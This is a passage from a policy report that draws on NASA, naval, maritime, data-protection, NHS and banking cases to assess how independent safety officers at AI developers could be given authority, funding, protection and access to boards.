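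Naval Reactors had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the risk of an accident had been higher than about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, the chance of such a clean record would have been less than 5%. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most people who might want to remove the director. Its leaders encourage minority opinions and tell managers that they must examine a decision critically themselves if nobody disagrees with it. A safety officer at an AI developer could likewise examine a report on a new model more closely when it is unanimous.

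SUBSAFE shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted to operate. After the Thresher sank, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent checkers had recertified it, even if nobody had found a fault. To adapt SUBSAFE's requirements, programme managers still need approval from two other groups, one that owns the technical requirements and one that verifies compliance.

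The Aerospace Corporation studies each Air Force launch from the design stage onwards, using its own laboratories, and then sends the Air Force a formal letter stating whether the vehicle is ready. The Board reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, and attributed the low rate to the Corporation's work. This gives the Corporation too much credit, because the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on them. The Board's source was also a 2002 briefing linked to the Corporation itself. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but we can't tell from it how much was due to independent checking.

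The comparison also complicates the case for a safety officer. The Board stressed that Naval Reactors makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate organisation that watches from outside. Those engineers are independent of the managers concerned with cost and schedule. At an AI developer, this would mean that a technical group outside the product teams sets the danger thresholds and has sole authority to grant exceptions. A safety officer could lead that group or check its work for the company's board, but not both.

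### How far to trust the inquiries

Accident investigators know which warning turned out to be true, which the people they investigate did not know at the time. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had a list of 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy a Shuttle and its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. A safety officer who insisted on fixing all of them would have grounded the Shuttle permanently. An officer with time to contest only ten would have needed good judgement or luck to include foam loss, which caused the accident.

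Some of the evidence is less open to the objection about hindsight because it dates from before anyone knew the outcome. When the chair of the Mission Management Team learned of the foam strike on Columbia, she looked up the reasons managers had given for continuing to fly after a strike on an earlier mission. In an e-mail written while Columbia was still in orbit, she called them "lousy". NASA's own reviewers had also criticised the funding and independence of its safety staff for years before the accident. Both problems had therefore been noticed before the accident, though hindsight may have made them seem more decisive to the Board than they were.

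The inquiries also examined the flights that failed much more closely than those that succeeded. NASA flew 111 successful Shuttle missions up to 2003. Safety staff may have been equally silent before most of these, in which case silence is a poor predictor of disaster. They may also have prevented several accidents that no inquiry recorded. The Board's comparison with the Navy and the Air Force helps a little, but it chose those organisations because they had good records. It would have had no reason to include an organisation with the same structure and a poor record.

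Both NASA inquiries described in detail how warnings got lost. They also claimed that stronger safety staff could have saved the crews. That judgement deserves some weight because the investigators were well informed, but it is much harder to check than their account of the warnings.

### The remedy and how NASA changed it

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office direct authority over all the Shuttle programme's safety staff, and its own budget. It also recommended creating an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

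The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is easy to overlook. NASA classified only some foam strikes as anomalies, and only those entered its main problem database, which hid the extent of the trend. At an AI developer, a product team that can label a strange result "an artefact of the test" can keep it out of the safety officer's reports without breaking any rule.

NASA at first carried out the recommendation by giving authority to individual experts. The Administrator made the chief engineer responsible for technical authority, and the chief engineer issued "warrants" to specialists in specific systems or engineering fields. By May 2005, Rex Geveden, then chief engineer, had given warrants to 44 people, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). They were funded from a separate pool and did not report to programme managers. On matters of human safety they had the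 same authority as a programme manager, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. Geveden said people felt the system put engineers back on an equal footing with project managers. Any employee could now get a concern to him in at most two complaints.

The warrants did not last long. In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, began to move technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres, with the line of authority running through each centre's director to the Administrator. Under Griffin's plan, a programme manager could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Three separate groups had to approve a flight: the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the vehicle met them, and safety staff certified that the programme manager had complied.

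NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Funding still affects who can hold the authority. According to a NASA presentation, a lead safety specialist paid by a project can support the process but does not have technical authority.

An expert with a personal warrant is easy to identify and hard to bypass, but may know less about a project's daily work. Engineering departments know more, but their staff work alongside the people whose plans they may have to reject, and a centre's director also wants the centre's projects to succeed. Griffin's version separates setting requirements from meeting them more clearly than many AI developers do, because the people responsible for each report separately to the top of the organisation.

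No inquiry has compared the results of the two versions. The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a fatal accident before NASA retired it in 2011. That is encouraging, but if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of 2 losses in 113 flights, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights in a row.

### Starliner

In June 2024, two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five of its 28 small thrusters malfunctioned as it approached the station, and it briefly lost full control before docking. NASA and Boeing spent the summer trying to work out whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts back.

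On August 24, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty and have the astronauts return on a capsule from SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. All twelve officials and organisations that NASA polled at the review supported an uncrewed return (SpacePolicyOnline, 2024). They included all three technical authorities and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA set up after the Columbia accident to give it independent technical expertise. Wayne Hale, a former Shuttle programme manager, was a little surprised that nobody disagreed.

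The burden of proof was the reverse of what it had been with Columbia, so NASA's engineers didn't have to show that the thrusters would fail. NASA explained that uncertainty and a lack of agreement among its experts meant the Starliner capsule did not meet the requirements for carrying people. Ten days before the decision, Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, had spoken of "combating organizational silence", even if that meant moving slowly. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that DeLoach said most people did not yet feel they had enough data to decide.

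Starliner landed safely in New Mexico two weeks after the decision to return it without its crew. A thruster on the crew capsule failed and two others overheated, but astronauts on board would have survived. The decision could still have been right. If the experts had thought there was a 5% chance of killing the crew, for example, they would have been right to refuse, even though the capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20. For the same reason, a safety officer who stops a risky release will usually look overcautious afterwards.

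NASA's structure was only partly responsible for the decision. The organisations polled included the programme that managed Starliner, so the decision might have been the same without the technical authorities. NASA also had another way to bring the astronauts home, which made it much easier to decide against using Starliner. Many of its leaders remembered the Shuttle accidents, and Bill Nelson, the Administrator, had flown on the last mission before Challenger. Similarly, an AI developer with an older model that still meets its customers' needs may find it easier to delay a new one than a developer with nothing else to sell.

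The decision also looks less impressive after a later investigation, which NASA accepted as final and released in February 2026. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, had described the discussions in 2024 as tense but said there was no yelling or screaming. Witnesses told the investigators that people yelled in meetings, berated safety engineers while their own microphones were muted, and ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). One witness called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Management's public account was therefore a poor guide to how people had treated dissenters. A board that asks only the chief executive whether staff feel free to object could easily get a similarly misleading answer.

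The safety engineers' side still won, which suggests that a sound decision process can survive very bad behaviour. But people who have been through that may be less willing to object the next time. In the experiments on internal auditors, fear of personal consequences came from a written case, whereas Starliner's engineers had colleagues shouting at them about a decision that could kill two people they knew.

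NASA had also let the astronauts launch after thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and its investigations often stopped before they reached the root cause. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that there had been more than thirty scheduled attempts by the time Starliner launched, and that the investigators described growing schedule pressure and "decision fatigue". Some witnesses believed that the programme's management could succeed only if Starliner flew. Aerospace America reports that the investigators found NASA had at times overridden technical concerns because it wanted two companies able to carry its crews.

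One reason is that NASA didn't know Starliner well enough to certify with confidence that it was safe for people, because it had bought a service from Boeing under a fixed-price contract and supervised the work lightly. The technical authorities could refuse a flight, but they didn't understand the thrusters well enough to know that they should until the thrusters had failed with people on board.

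The programme also protected itself after the flight. NASA classifies any accident costing more than $2 million as a "Type A mishap", which triggers an independent investigation. Starliner's costs were about a hundred times that threshold, but NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme at first investigated itself. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, classified the flight as a Type A mishap in February 2026. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman stressed that the classification did not equate the flight with the loss of Challenger or Columbia.

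Isaacman has flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule and was criticising decisions made under earlier leaders, so some caution about his tone is reasonable. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also reached some similar conclusions. NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report lists technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, and the panel recommended that NASA declare mishaps and close calls promptly.

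### The five features compared

NASA's safety staff gained better access to decisions between 1986 and 2024, and eventually more authority. Their access to independent information improved more slowly.

| Feature | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | Starliner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Safety heads at two centres worked under the managers they checked | The head of safety reported to the Administrator, but a key official at Johnson also served the programme | Technical authority ran from the Administrator through the centres, outside the programme |
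| Access to the top | No safety representative at the final launch discussions | Safety staff attended the main meetings but were largely silent | NASA polled the technical authorities directly before the decision |
| Information and staff | About a third of one person at headquarters, and few reports from Marshall | Staff depended on the programme's money and couldn't do detailed analysis | Independent experts studied the thrusters, but NASA knew too little about the design before launch |
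| Authority | A launch constraint existed, but senior managers didn't know about it | Headquarters signed the launch certificate without independent analysis behind it | A lack of expert agreement was enough to keep the crew off the capsule |
| Pay and protection | Staff numbers fell as flights increased | The programme's budget paid for the experts who checked it | Colleagues berated safety engineers who objected |

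The inquiries barely cover salaries, bonuses or legal protection, so the last row is mostly about budgets and how colleagues behaved. NASA's engineers also hold no shares that rise in value after a successful launch. Schedule pressure and loyalty to a programme were enough to distort decisions without that financial incentive, and an officer at an AI developer may face all three.

The evidence in these cases is strongest for funding independent analysis, because both Shuttle inquiries, the 1990 audit and the Board's comparison with the Navy all noted its absence. A board could give a safety officer a budget that only the board can cut, large enough to cover the staff and computing power needed to rerun the hacking tests. NASA's experience suggests that attending the release meeting will add little if the officer has to ask the head of product for staff or computing power.

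The Starliner decision and SUBSAFE also support a rule that is easy to write down. A developer could decide in advance to delay a release if its own testers, the safety officer and any outside evaluators can't agree that the model is safe enough. Without such a rule, the safety officer may have only the days before a launch to prove that a model is dangerous, to people who would prefer not to run the test that could prove it.

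## Inspections of officer roles required by law

A developer that gives its safety officer a protected budget can take it away the following year, but a legal requirement is harder to drop. Lawmakers and regulators have already created similar roles in other fields. Shipping companies must have a designated person ashore, who links crews to the company's top managers. European Union law requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. Hospitals in England must have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who helps staff raise concerns. All three requirements put officers in place but left employers to decide much of what makes an officer effective, and there is little evidence on whether the requirements have made anyone safer.

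| Role | Access to the top | Special protection from dismissal | Second job | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated person ashore | Direct access to the highest level of management | None in the shipping code | Allowed | Governments, or certifiers that act for them |
| Data protection officer | Reports to the highest level of management | The employer can't dismiss the officer for doing the job | Allowed if it creates no conflict of interest | National data protection regulators |
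| Freedom to Speak Up Guardian | National guidance expects reports to the board, but each employer decides | None in the requirement | Allowed | The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals |

### The designated person ashore

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing about 190 people. In April 1990 a fire on another ferry, the Scandinavian Star, killed 158. According to *Designated Person Ashore* (Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen, 2014), investigations after these accidents pointed to a poor safety culture in the companies' offices as well as on board.

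The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, responded with the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which covers how companies manage safety. According to AFCAN, a French association of ships' captains, the British defended the idea of a designated person during the negotiations, and the agency's assembly approved it in 1993. The code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in July 1998, and for other ships above 500 gross tonnage in July 2002.

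The designated person works in the company's office and is a contact for the crew. They monitor safety on each ship, check that it gets enough money and support from shore, and usually carry out its yearly safety audit.

Nearly all shipping companies should comply on paper, because they can't operate ships commercially without certificates showing that they follow the ISM Code. The Code requires the designated person to have access to the "highest level of management", but it doesn't define that term or require access to the board. At V.Ships Norway, a ship management company, the designated person reports to the director of marine safety and quality and can also go straight to the managing director, which meets the requirement. However, Sollien and colleagues point out that a managing director may neglect a warning to cover up poor work, or to make everything look good to the board. The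 ferry company Color Line goes further than the Code requires by giving its designated person a line to the chairman.

Some companies interpret the requirement so loosely that it becomes pointless. In AFCAN's *The ISM designated person ashore* (2018), a specialist in the ISM Code complains that certifiers still let the chief executive serve as the designated person, and admits to having given up arguing with them. If the chief executive ignored a safety problem, a captain at such a company would have to report this to the chief executive.

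There is much less evidence on how the role works in practice. Sollien and colleagues interviewed four designated persons, all former captains. Two worked for a tanker company, one for a dry-cargo company and one for a ferry line. All four had direct access to top management and were willing to bypass the technical department, though they would normally try to settle a problem with it first. They said top managers took their reports seriously. Money was always an issue, but they could order safety equipment if they could justify the cost.

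Four people who agreed to discuss their jobs can't represent a worldwide industry, and they had reasons to describe their employers kindly. The researchers also talked to two outside experts, one of them from a classification society, which inspects and certifies ships. The society's surveyors found faults that designated persons should have caught in their own audits. The surveyors also met designated persons who barely had the recommended qualifications, and this was apparently not unusual. The surveyors' job was to check the ship's safety system, not the designated person's qualifications, so an unqualified person could keep the job even after a surveyor had noticed.

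Sollien and colleagues did not interview crews, so they can't tell whether sailors trust the channel. A designated person would not know about warnings that sailors kept to themselves. The researchers note that many sailors come from cultures with strong hierarchies, which can affect how they answer an auditor's questions. V.Ships has an anonymous line for the crew, which might help if sailors believe that it is anonymous.

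Access to managers can also give those managers a chance to soften a report. The crew must correct serious faults before the ship leaves port, but deciding which faults are that serious takes judgement. The researchers think a designated person is unlikely to report a serious fault without consulting senior managers, who might agree to downgrade it so the ship isn't held in port. They suggest reporting to the chairman might be better in such cases. An AI safety officer could face the same pressure to call the weak hacking tests a "minor limitation" the day before a launch.

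Accident reports provide little evidence on whether the role reduces harm. Sollien and colleagues looked at nine British investigations of accidents from 2006 to 2012 and at two prominent Norwegian accidents, one of which killed eight people. The investigators had examined the companies' safety systems but had not specifically discussed the designated person. All four officers interviewed feared becoming scapegoats if someone could prove them negligent, and this omission may reassure officers who share that fear. But it also means we can't tell from the reports whether anyone on those ships tried to warn the designated person, or what happened if they did.

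Even a sharp fall in accidents after 1998 would be weak evidence that the role works, because the ISM Code introduced safety management systems, regular audits and near-miss reporting at the same time. Most cargo ships had four more years to comply than tankers did, so a researcher could compare the two groups during that period, but the comparison would measure the effect of the whole Code. Oil companies and other big customers also began to demand that shipowners follow the Code, which complicates the comparison further.

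Owners can also be slow to act when they know about a danger. Mondaq's *The Crucial Role of the DPA in Casualty Response* describes a ship in trouble whose owners did not let the captain connect tugs until many hours after the incident began. By then the ship had touched the bottom once and was about to run aground on a falling tide. The article presents the case as proof of how much a designated person matters in an emergency. The case shows at least as well that direct access to the people in charge is not enough if they are reluctant to spend money.

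### The data protection officer

Data protection officers have stronger legal protection than designated persons. Under article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an employer can't tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can have other duties, but not ones that create a conflict of interest, so a company shouldn't ask its officer to judge data practices they designed.

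In 2023, 25 national regulators, coordinating through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), examined how the role of data protection officer was working. The EDPB, which brings Europe's privacy regulators together, published the results the following January as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action. Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most of the officers said they had the skills and knowledge they needed, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The EDPB found this encouraging, but also listed obstacles that officers faced and recommended ways to strengthen their position.

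These answers should be treated with caution. Inside Privacy's *EDPB 2023 Coordinated Enforcement Framework on DPOs* reports that the regulators sent their questionnaire to a selection of organisations, and that some regulators altered it slightly. That makes comparisons between countries less reliable. More importantly, an organisation has good reason to give its regulator a flattering account, and an officer whose employer may read the answers has good reason to go along with it. The independence that A&O Shearman describes is also based on what officers said they felt, and the survey could not show how they behaved when an executive wanted to launch a product they thought was unlawful.

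The survey could not show whether people's data was safer either, because it was about the officers' position. Anu Talus, then chair of the EDPB, said in its press release that the officers play an important part in compliance and in protecting people's rights. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing breaches at similar organisations with strong and weak officers. Even that comparison could mislead because, as with near misses, good officers probably report more breaches.

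The ban on dismissal is limited because it depends on the employer's reason. Suppose an AI safety officer with the same protection objects to the hacking tests. The chief executive could not lawfully fire the officer for objecting, but could announce six months later that the company was merging its safety and research departments and no longer needed the post. The officer would then have to argue that this was not the real reason. Requiring the board to approve any dismissal or change to the post, as international guidance recommends for chief risk officers, avoids some of that argument because the rule applies whatever the reason. The two protections would work well together, since a board may also want to remove an awkward officer.

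### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The evidence from English hospitals is much more detailed. A public inquiry into terrible care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust blamed the trust's board for not listening enough to patients and staff. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry, then reviewed how staff in the National Health Service (NHS) raised concerns. In 2015 he proposed a guardian for every NHS trust, the type of organisation that runs public hospitals. Trusts had to start appointing guardians in October 2016. The requirement is in a contract rather than a statute, but trusts can't opt out of it.

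*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) found that NHS trusts had to have a guardian but could decide almost everything else about the role. National guidance described what guardians should do, but it was not binding, and trusts had to pay for the role out of their existing budgets. The researchers interviewed 87 guardians and then spent three months at each of six trusts, where they watched meetings, read board papers and interviewed staff and leaders.

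Of the 87 guardians, 44 had a day a week or less for the role, and some had no set time. Only 11 worked as guardians full-time, and 59 had another job in the trust, such as nurse specialist, radiographer or human resources adviser. Jones and colleagues asked them all whether they had enough time to do what the role required.

| Time for the role each week | Guardians | Said they could fully or mostly do it |
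|---|---|---|
| 0–1 day | 44 | 24 (55%) |
| 2–3 days | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| 4–5 days | 15 | 12 (80%) |

Surprisingly, more than half of the guardians with a day or less felt they could manage. The interviews suggest that some did so by working unpaid overtime or borrowing hours from their main job, which left colleagues to cover for them. Others dealt with the concerns that reached them but had no time to look for patterns or encourage more people to come forward. One guardian with no set time had not tried to advertise the role, because there would have been no time to deal with the response. These guardians could believe they were doing the job because they had narrowed it, and the data protection officers who told regulators they were doing well may have done the same.

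A second job had advantages. One guardian who also advised on equality saw incident reports and bullying complaints they would not otherwise have seen, and could use these to spot departments in trouble. Guardians who were also clinicians had more credibility when a concern was about treatment. Those who were senior managers could get answers from executives who ignored more junior guardians, but some staff found them too senior to approach. One guardian who had a day a week for the role resigned because clinical work had to come first.

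Trusts also chose their guardians in different ways. Fifty-four of the 87 guardians went through a formal, competitive process. The other 33 got the post informally, often after a senior manager or board member approached them. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was the guardian. At every trust that consulted its staff, they wanted a full-time post open to outsiders, and an outsider got the job. Executives who pick a guardian they already know may be choosing someone capable, but also someone they expect to be easy to work with.

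Small shortages of money or space could do a lot of damage. Some guardians had no budget for leaflets or no private room. One resigned partly because a conversation with a worried colleague took place outside in the rain. Another turned down an office near the executives because junior staff would never have dared to visit it. An AI developer that puts its safety officer next to the chief executive might deter junior staff in the same way, although the officer would also need to be close enough to hear about a launch before it happened.

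#### Board access and independence

Jones and colleagues visited six trusts and scored how closely each arrangement matched national expectations, from 0 (no match) to 2 (close match). Three trusts scored 2 for reporting to the board and contact with senior leaders, but none of them scored 2 for independence. The only trust that scored 2 for independence, which the researchers call Providence, scored 1 for board reporting.

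The guardian at Providence was a clinician who had no earlier ties to the executives and once had to ask in a meeting what "comms" meant. Guardians elsewhere had managed projects for senior leaders or held a junior version of the post, and one had written the job specification. They knew how to get things done, but at several trusts leaders redirected them when they went beyond what the organisation expected. Two guardians who resisted described symptoms resembling burnout.

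Being an outsider was not enough to make a guardian independent either. At a trust the researchers call Concord, the guardian was also a clinician without close ties to the leaders, but had little support from them, and the trust scored 0 for both independence and board reporting. The study shows that an officer can report regularly to an interested board and still adopt management's view of which problems matter. With only six trusts and a three-point scale, it can't establish how access affects independence.

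The trusts with the best overall scores, Albany and Columbus, had full-time guardians with administrative help and outside counselling. The trusts added resources when they saw how much work the role involved. Both already had the regulator's top rating for leadership, so the guardians may have done well because their trusts were well run, a selection effect like the one in the bank studies.

#### What the number of concerns means

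The trusts Columbus and Montgomery both had the top rating for leadership, but Columbus recorded 223 concerns in a year and Montgomery recorded 22. Montgomery's guardian had six hours a week for the role. Its leaders saw no need for more time because they believed that a good system would produce few concerns, even though they knew of evidence that theirs could work better. The trusts may also have differed in size, but Montgomery's low number was poor evidence that its staff had little to report.

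Guardians counted cases differently. Some recorded every conversation in a corridor, while others recorded only what they considered proper concerns. One counted a complaint from 10 to 12 people as a single case, against national guidance. Trivial complaints could also matter, as when one guardian looked into a report of a broken shredder and found confidential papers lying around the room.

Nationally, the number of cases staff brought to guardians rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). Some of that growth reflects a larger scheme, as the office, which trained and supported the guardians, expanded it from over 500 guardians in late 2018 to more than 1,500. Between April and September 2025, 17% of cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour.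 Many guardians had expected to deal mainly with patient safety. Bullying can endanger patients by keeping staff quiet. Even so, a safety officer at an AI developer could also end up spending most of their time on disputes between colleagues.

About three-quarters of those who gave feedback in the same six months said they would speak up again. In 2.6% of cases, guardians recorded signs of retaliation or other harm to the person who spoke up. Both figures may make outcomes look better than they were. The number of people who gave feedback was less than a third of the number of cases, and the unhappiest may not have replied. Retaliation can also be hard to prove or come after a guardian has closed the case.

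The survey of all NHS staff is less encouraging. In 2025, nine years after trusts began appointing guardians, its score for confidence in speaking up fell to a five-year low. About 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. Most of those surveyed had probably never used a guardian, and confidence might have fallen further without the scheme.

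None of these figures measures harm to patients. Jones and colleagues did not try to estimate it, and argued that comparing guardians' performance across trusts was pointless because the role varied so much. The national officials and other experts they interviewed thought that guardians had raised awareness but had not yet noticeably changed the culture of the NHS. Penny Dash's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), commissioned by the government and published by the Department of Health and Social Care, found only relatively small improvements from the considerable resources spent on safety over the previous five to ten years. That finding covers many programmes besides the guardians, so it is weak evidence about them in particular.

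#### The closure of the national office

Dash also concluded that the National Guardian's Office duplicated work trusts and other providers were doing, and was too distant from the people it was meant to influence. The government accepted the recommendation to close it, and the office shut on June 30, 2026. The NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires trusts to have guardians.

NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who is now responsible for what. NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, provides basic training, supports guardians and collects data from trusts. Employers are responsible for ensuring that guardians complete the training and, from 2027, for arranging psychological support. The public register of guardians and the programme of national reviews into where speaking up was failing have both closed. The Care Quality Commission checks trusts' arrangements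 when it inspects their leadership.

Losing the reviews may not matter much, since many of those consulted felt that the reviews had not had the intended impact. Losing an outside body that guardians could call for advice seems more serious. NHS England still offers confidential advice, but it is also a regulator, and some people told it that guardians might hesitate to approach a regulator. Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal (2026) warned of a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. It is too early to know whether they are right. But *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) describes a survey in which guardians were already asking for more authority to challenge poor practice and complaining about inadequate funding and workspace. The change gives more responsibility to the employers who had left those problems unsolved.

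### What the law secured and what it left to employers

The requirements ensured that there was a named person and, for ships and personal data, that this person had a route to top management. For data protection officers, the law also removed one reason for dismissal. It is hard to tell how much that protection added. Most data protection officers said they could act independently, but the four designated persons, who had no comparable protection under the ISM Code, were also willing to go over their colleagues' heads. Guardians were hindered less often by threats to fire them than by too little time, too little money and uninterested superiors, and a ban on dismissal would not have fixed these problems.

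A ban on conflicting roles would also have missed many of the problems in hospitals. A radiographer who is a guardian for half a day a week has no obvious conflict of interest, but has too little time. The ban on double roles in the EU's Code of Practice for AI could allow a company to give the job of monitoring risk to a general counsel who already works 60 hours a week. A minimum amount of time and staff for a safety officer may therefore matter as much as a ban on conflicting duties.

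Employers also kept control over what happened after a warning. A designated person can reach the managing director and a guardian can address the board, but neither right obliges anyone to fix the problem. Requiring directors to answer the officer in writing, with reasons, would make it harder for them to ignore a warning and later claim they had never understood it, though they could still disagree with the officer.

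Inspectors could do more to find out whether these roles work. They can easily check that an officer exists, has completed the training and appears on an organisation chart, but a chief executive who doubles as the designated person can pass that check. An inspector at an AI developer could instead choose a few recent disputes about releases, ask the engineers what they originally reported, and compare their answers with what the directors received. If the engineers had written that one attempt per hacking task was far too few, but the board had read that testing was "broadly complete", the inspector would have found the filtering that the officer was supposed to prevent.

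## Cases of officers bypassed, removed or blamed

An inspector who confirms that a warning reached the board still needs to know what happened to the person who sent it. HBOS, a British bank, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, who says it did so because he had warned the board. Managers at the investment bank Lehman Brothers ignored a limit meant to restrain them. Silicon Valley Bank had nobody acting as chief risk officer for about eight months. Credit Suisse had many risk staff, but they failed to act on an obvious danger. American authorities also pursued three officers personally. One had concealed a crime, and the cases against the other two ended without a fine.

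### A dismissal after a warning

Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2002. He checked whether executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back Crosby claims* quotes Moore as saying that he presented critical research to the audit committee and the board, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, then personally fired him in November 2004. In written evidence to Parliament, quoted in StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, Moore said he had told the board "they ought to slow down". In October 2008 the government had to put billions of pounds into HBOS, and Lloyds TSB then took it over.

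HBOS denied that the warning had anything to do with the dismissal. It told the BBC that it had made Moore redundant in a restructuring and replaced him with a banker who had 20 years' experience. Crosby said there was no substance to the allegations. According to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, the accounting firm KPMG assessed the dismissal for the FSA in April 2005 and did not support Moore's account.

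Moore replies that the regulator required banks to have someone in his role, so HBOS could not have made it redundant. That is a good objection to calling his departure a redundancy, but HBOS could have kept the post and still wanted someone else in it. He also complains, in Insurance Times' *HBOS whistleblower claims Treasury evidence withheld*, that nobody has used his detailed evidence to cross-examine Crosby or the others involved. Without that cross-examination, outsiders can't be sure why he lost his job.

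Moore's case suggests that direct board access is not enough. He seems to have had some, and by his account the warning reached the directors in his own words, but they did not act on it. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal might not have saved him either. Moore says Crosby told him that he had lost the confidence of both executives and non-executive directors, but would not explain why. If that was true of the directors, they would probably have voted for the dismissal, though a vote would have revealed it if Crosby was wrong. A stronger rule would make the directors hear the officer first and then give their reasons in writing.

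When HBOS replaced Moore, it also raised the rank of the post by having his successor report directly to the chief executive. Even with the higher rank, a successor who believed that Moore had lost the job for speaking up would have had good reason to be more careful about reporting bad news.

The public learned of the dispute only in February 2009, after Moore had sent his evidence to Parliament. Crosby, by then the FSA's deputy chairman, resigned from the regulator. Professional Adviser's *HBOS sacked gagged bank risk whistleblower* relays a newspaper report that HBOS had gagged Moore as well as sacking him. The FSA had KPMG's assessment, so any gag would have hidden the dispute from shareholders, customers and members of Parliament instead. An AI developer could do the same by paying a departing safety officer to keep quiet about the hacking tests.

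### A limit that managers set aside

A company can also bypass its risk staff without dismissing anyone. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, a risk department of roughly 450 people, and a limit on the size of any single transaction. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that management decided in late 2006 to disregard that limit because it had cost Lehman profitable deals. The firm then agreed to dozens of transactions far larger than its limits allowed.

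By the summer of 2007, some executives worried that Lehman could not fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, said "this is why one has concentration limits". Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

Lehman also ran regular stress tests, which estimate how much a firm would lose in various bad scenarios, but left out its riskiest property and private equity investments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lehman’s collapse was all its own fault*. This may be worse than ignoring a risk limit, because anyone who knows the limit can see that management has broken it, while people who see only a reassuring test result can't tell what was left out. Weak hacking tests would mislead an AI developer's board in the same way.

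Valukas found, according to the Mail & Guardian, that Lehman's managers had used their business judgement and were largely not liable for the collapse, although the firm might have claims against its former chief executive, Dick Fuld. The law gives managers wide freedom to take commercial risks that turn out badly, so an officer they overrule can't expect much help from it.

Managers sometimes have good reasons to raise a limit, since a fixed one would block safe deals as well as dangerous ones. The problem at Lehman was that the people who wanted the deals could also waive the limit. A danger threshold at an AI developer has the same weakness if the executives who want a launch can change it. The officer who enforces the threshold will then seem powerful only until enforcing it would delay something valuable.

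### An empty post

Laura Izurieta, the chief risk officer of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the bank that October. Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and worked in New York, across the country from most of the bank's other senior executives. SVB failed in March 2023, the biggest American bank failure in more than a decade.

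The timing was bad because interest rates had just started to rise. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that, in the same month Izurieta stopped work, SVB hired a consultant whose report deemed its deposits safer than the bank had previously assumed. The consultant may have had sound reasons, but such a reassuring finding needed sceptical review, and the executive best placed to provide it was no longer working.

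The vacancy probably explains only a small part of the failure. SVB's bonds lost value because it had bought them before interest rates rose, when it still had a risk officer. A successor appointed in May 2022 would have had about ten months to persuade the other executives to accept a loss on the bonds or pay for protection against a larger one. The first of the four main findings in the Federal Reserve's (2023) review of the collapse was that the board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks. The slow replacement may have been a symptom of that failure, since a board that valued the role would probably have filled it faster.

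Outside supervisors did not make up for the missing officer. The Federal Reserve admitted that its staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. A rule requiring a developer to tell a regulator when its safety officer leaves would therefore help only if the regulator acted on the news.

Eight months is long enough for an AI developer to release several models. A developer could name a deputy in advance and agree not to release a significantly more capable model while both posts are empty. That rule would also give the chief executive a reason to hire quickly, but it might not encourage a good choice.

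### Risk staff who did not act

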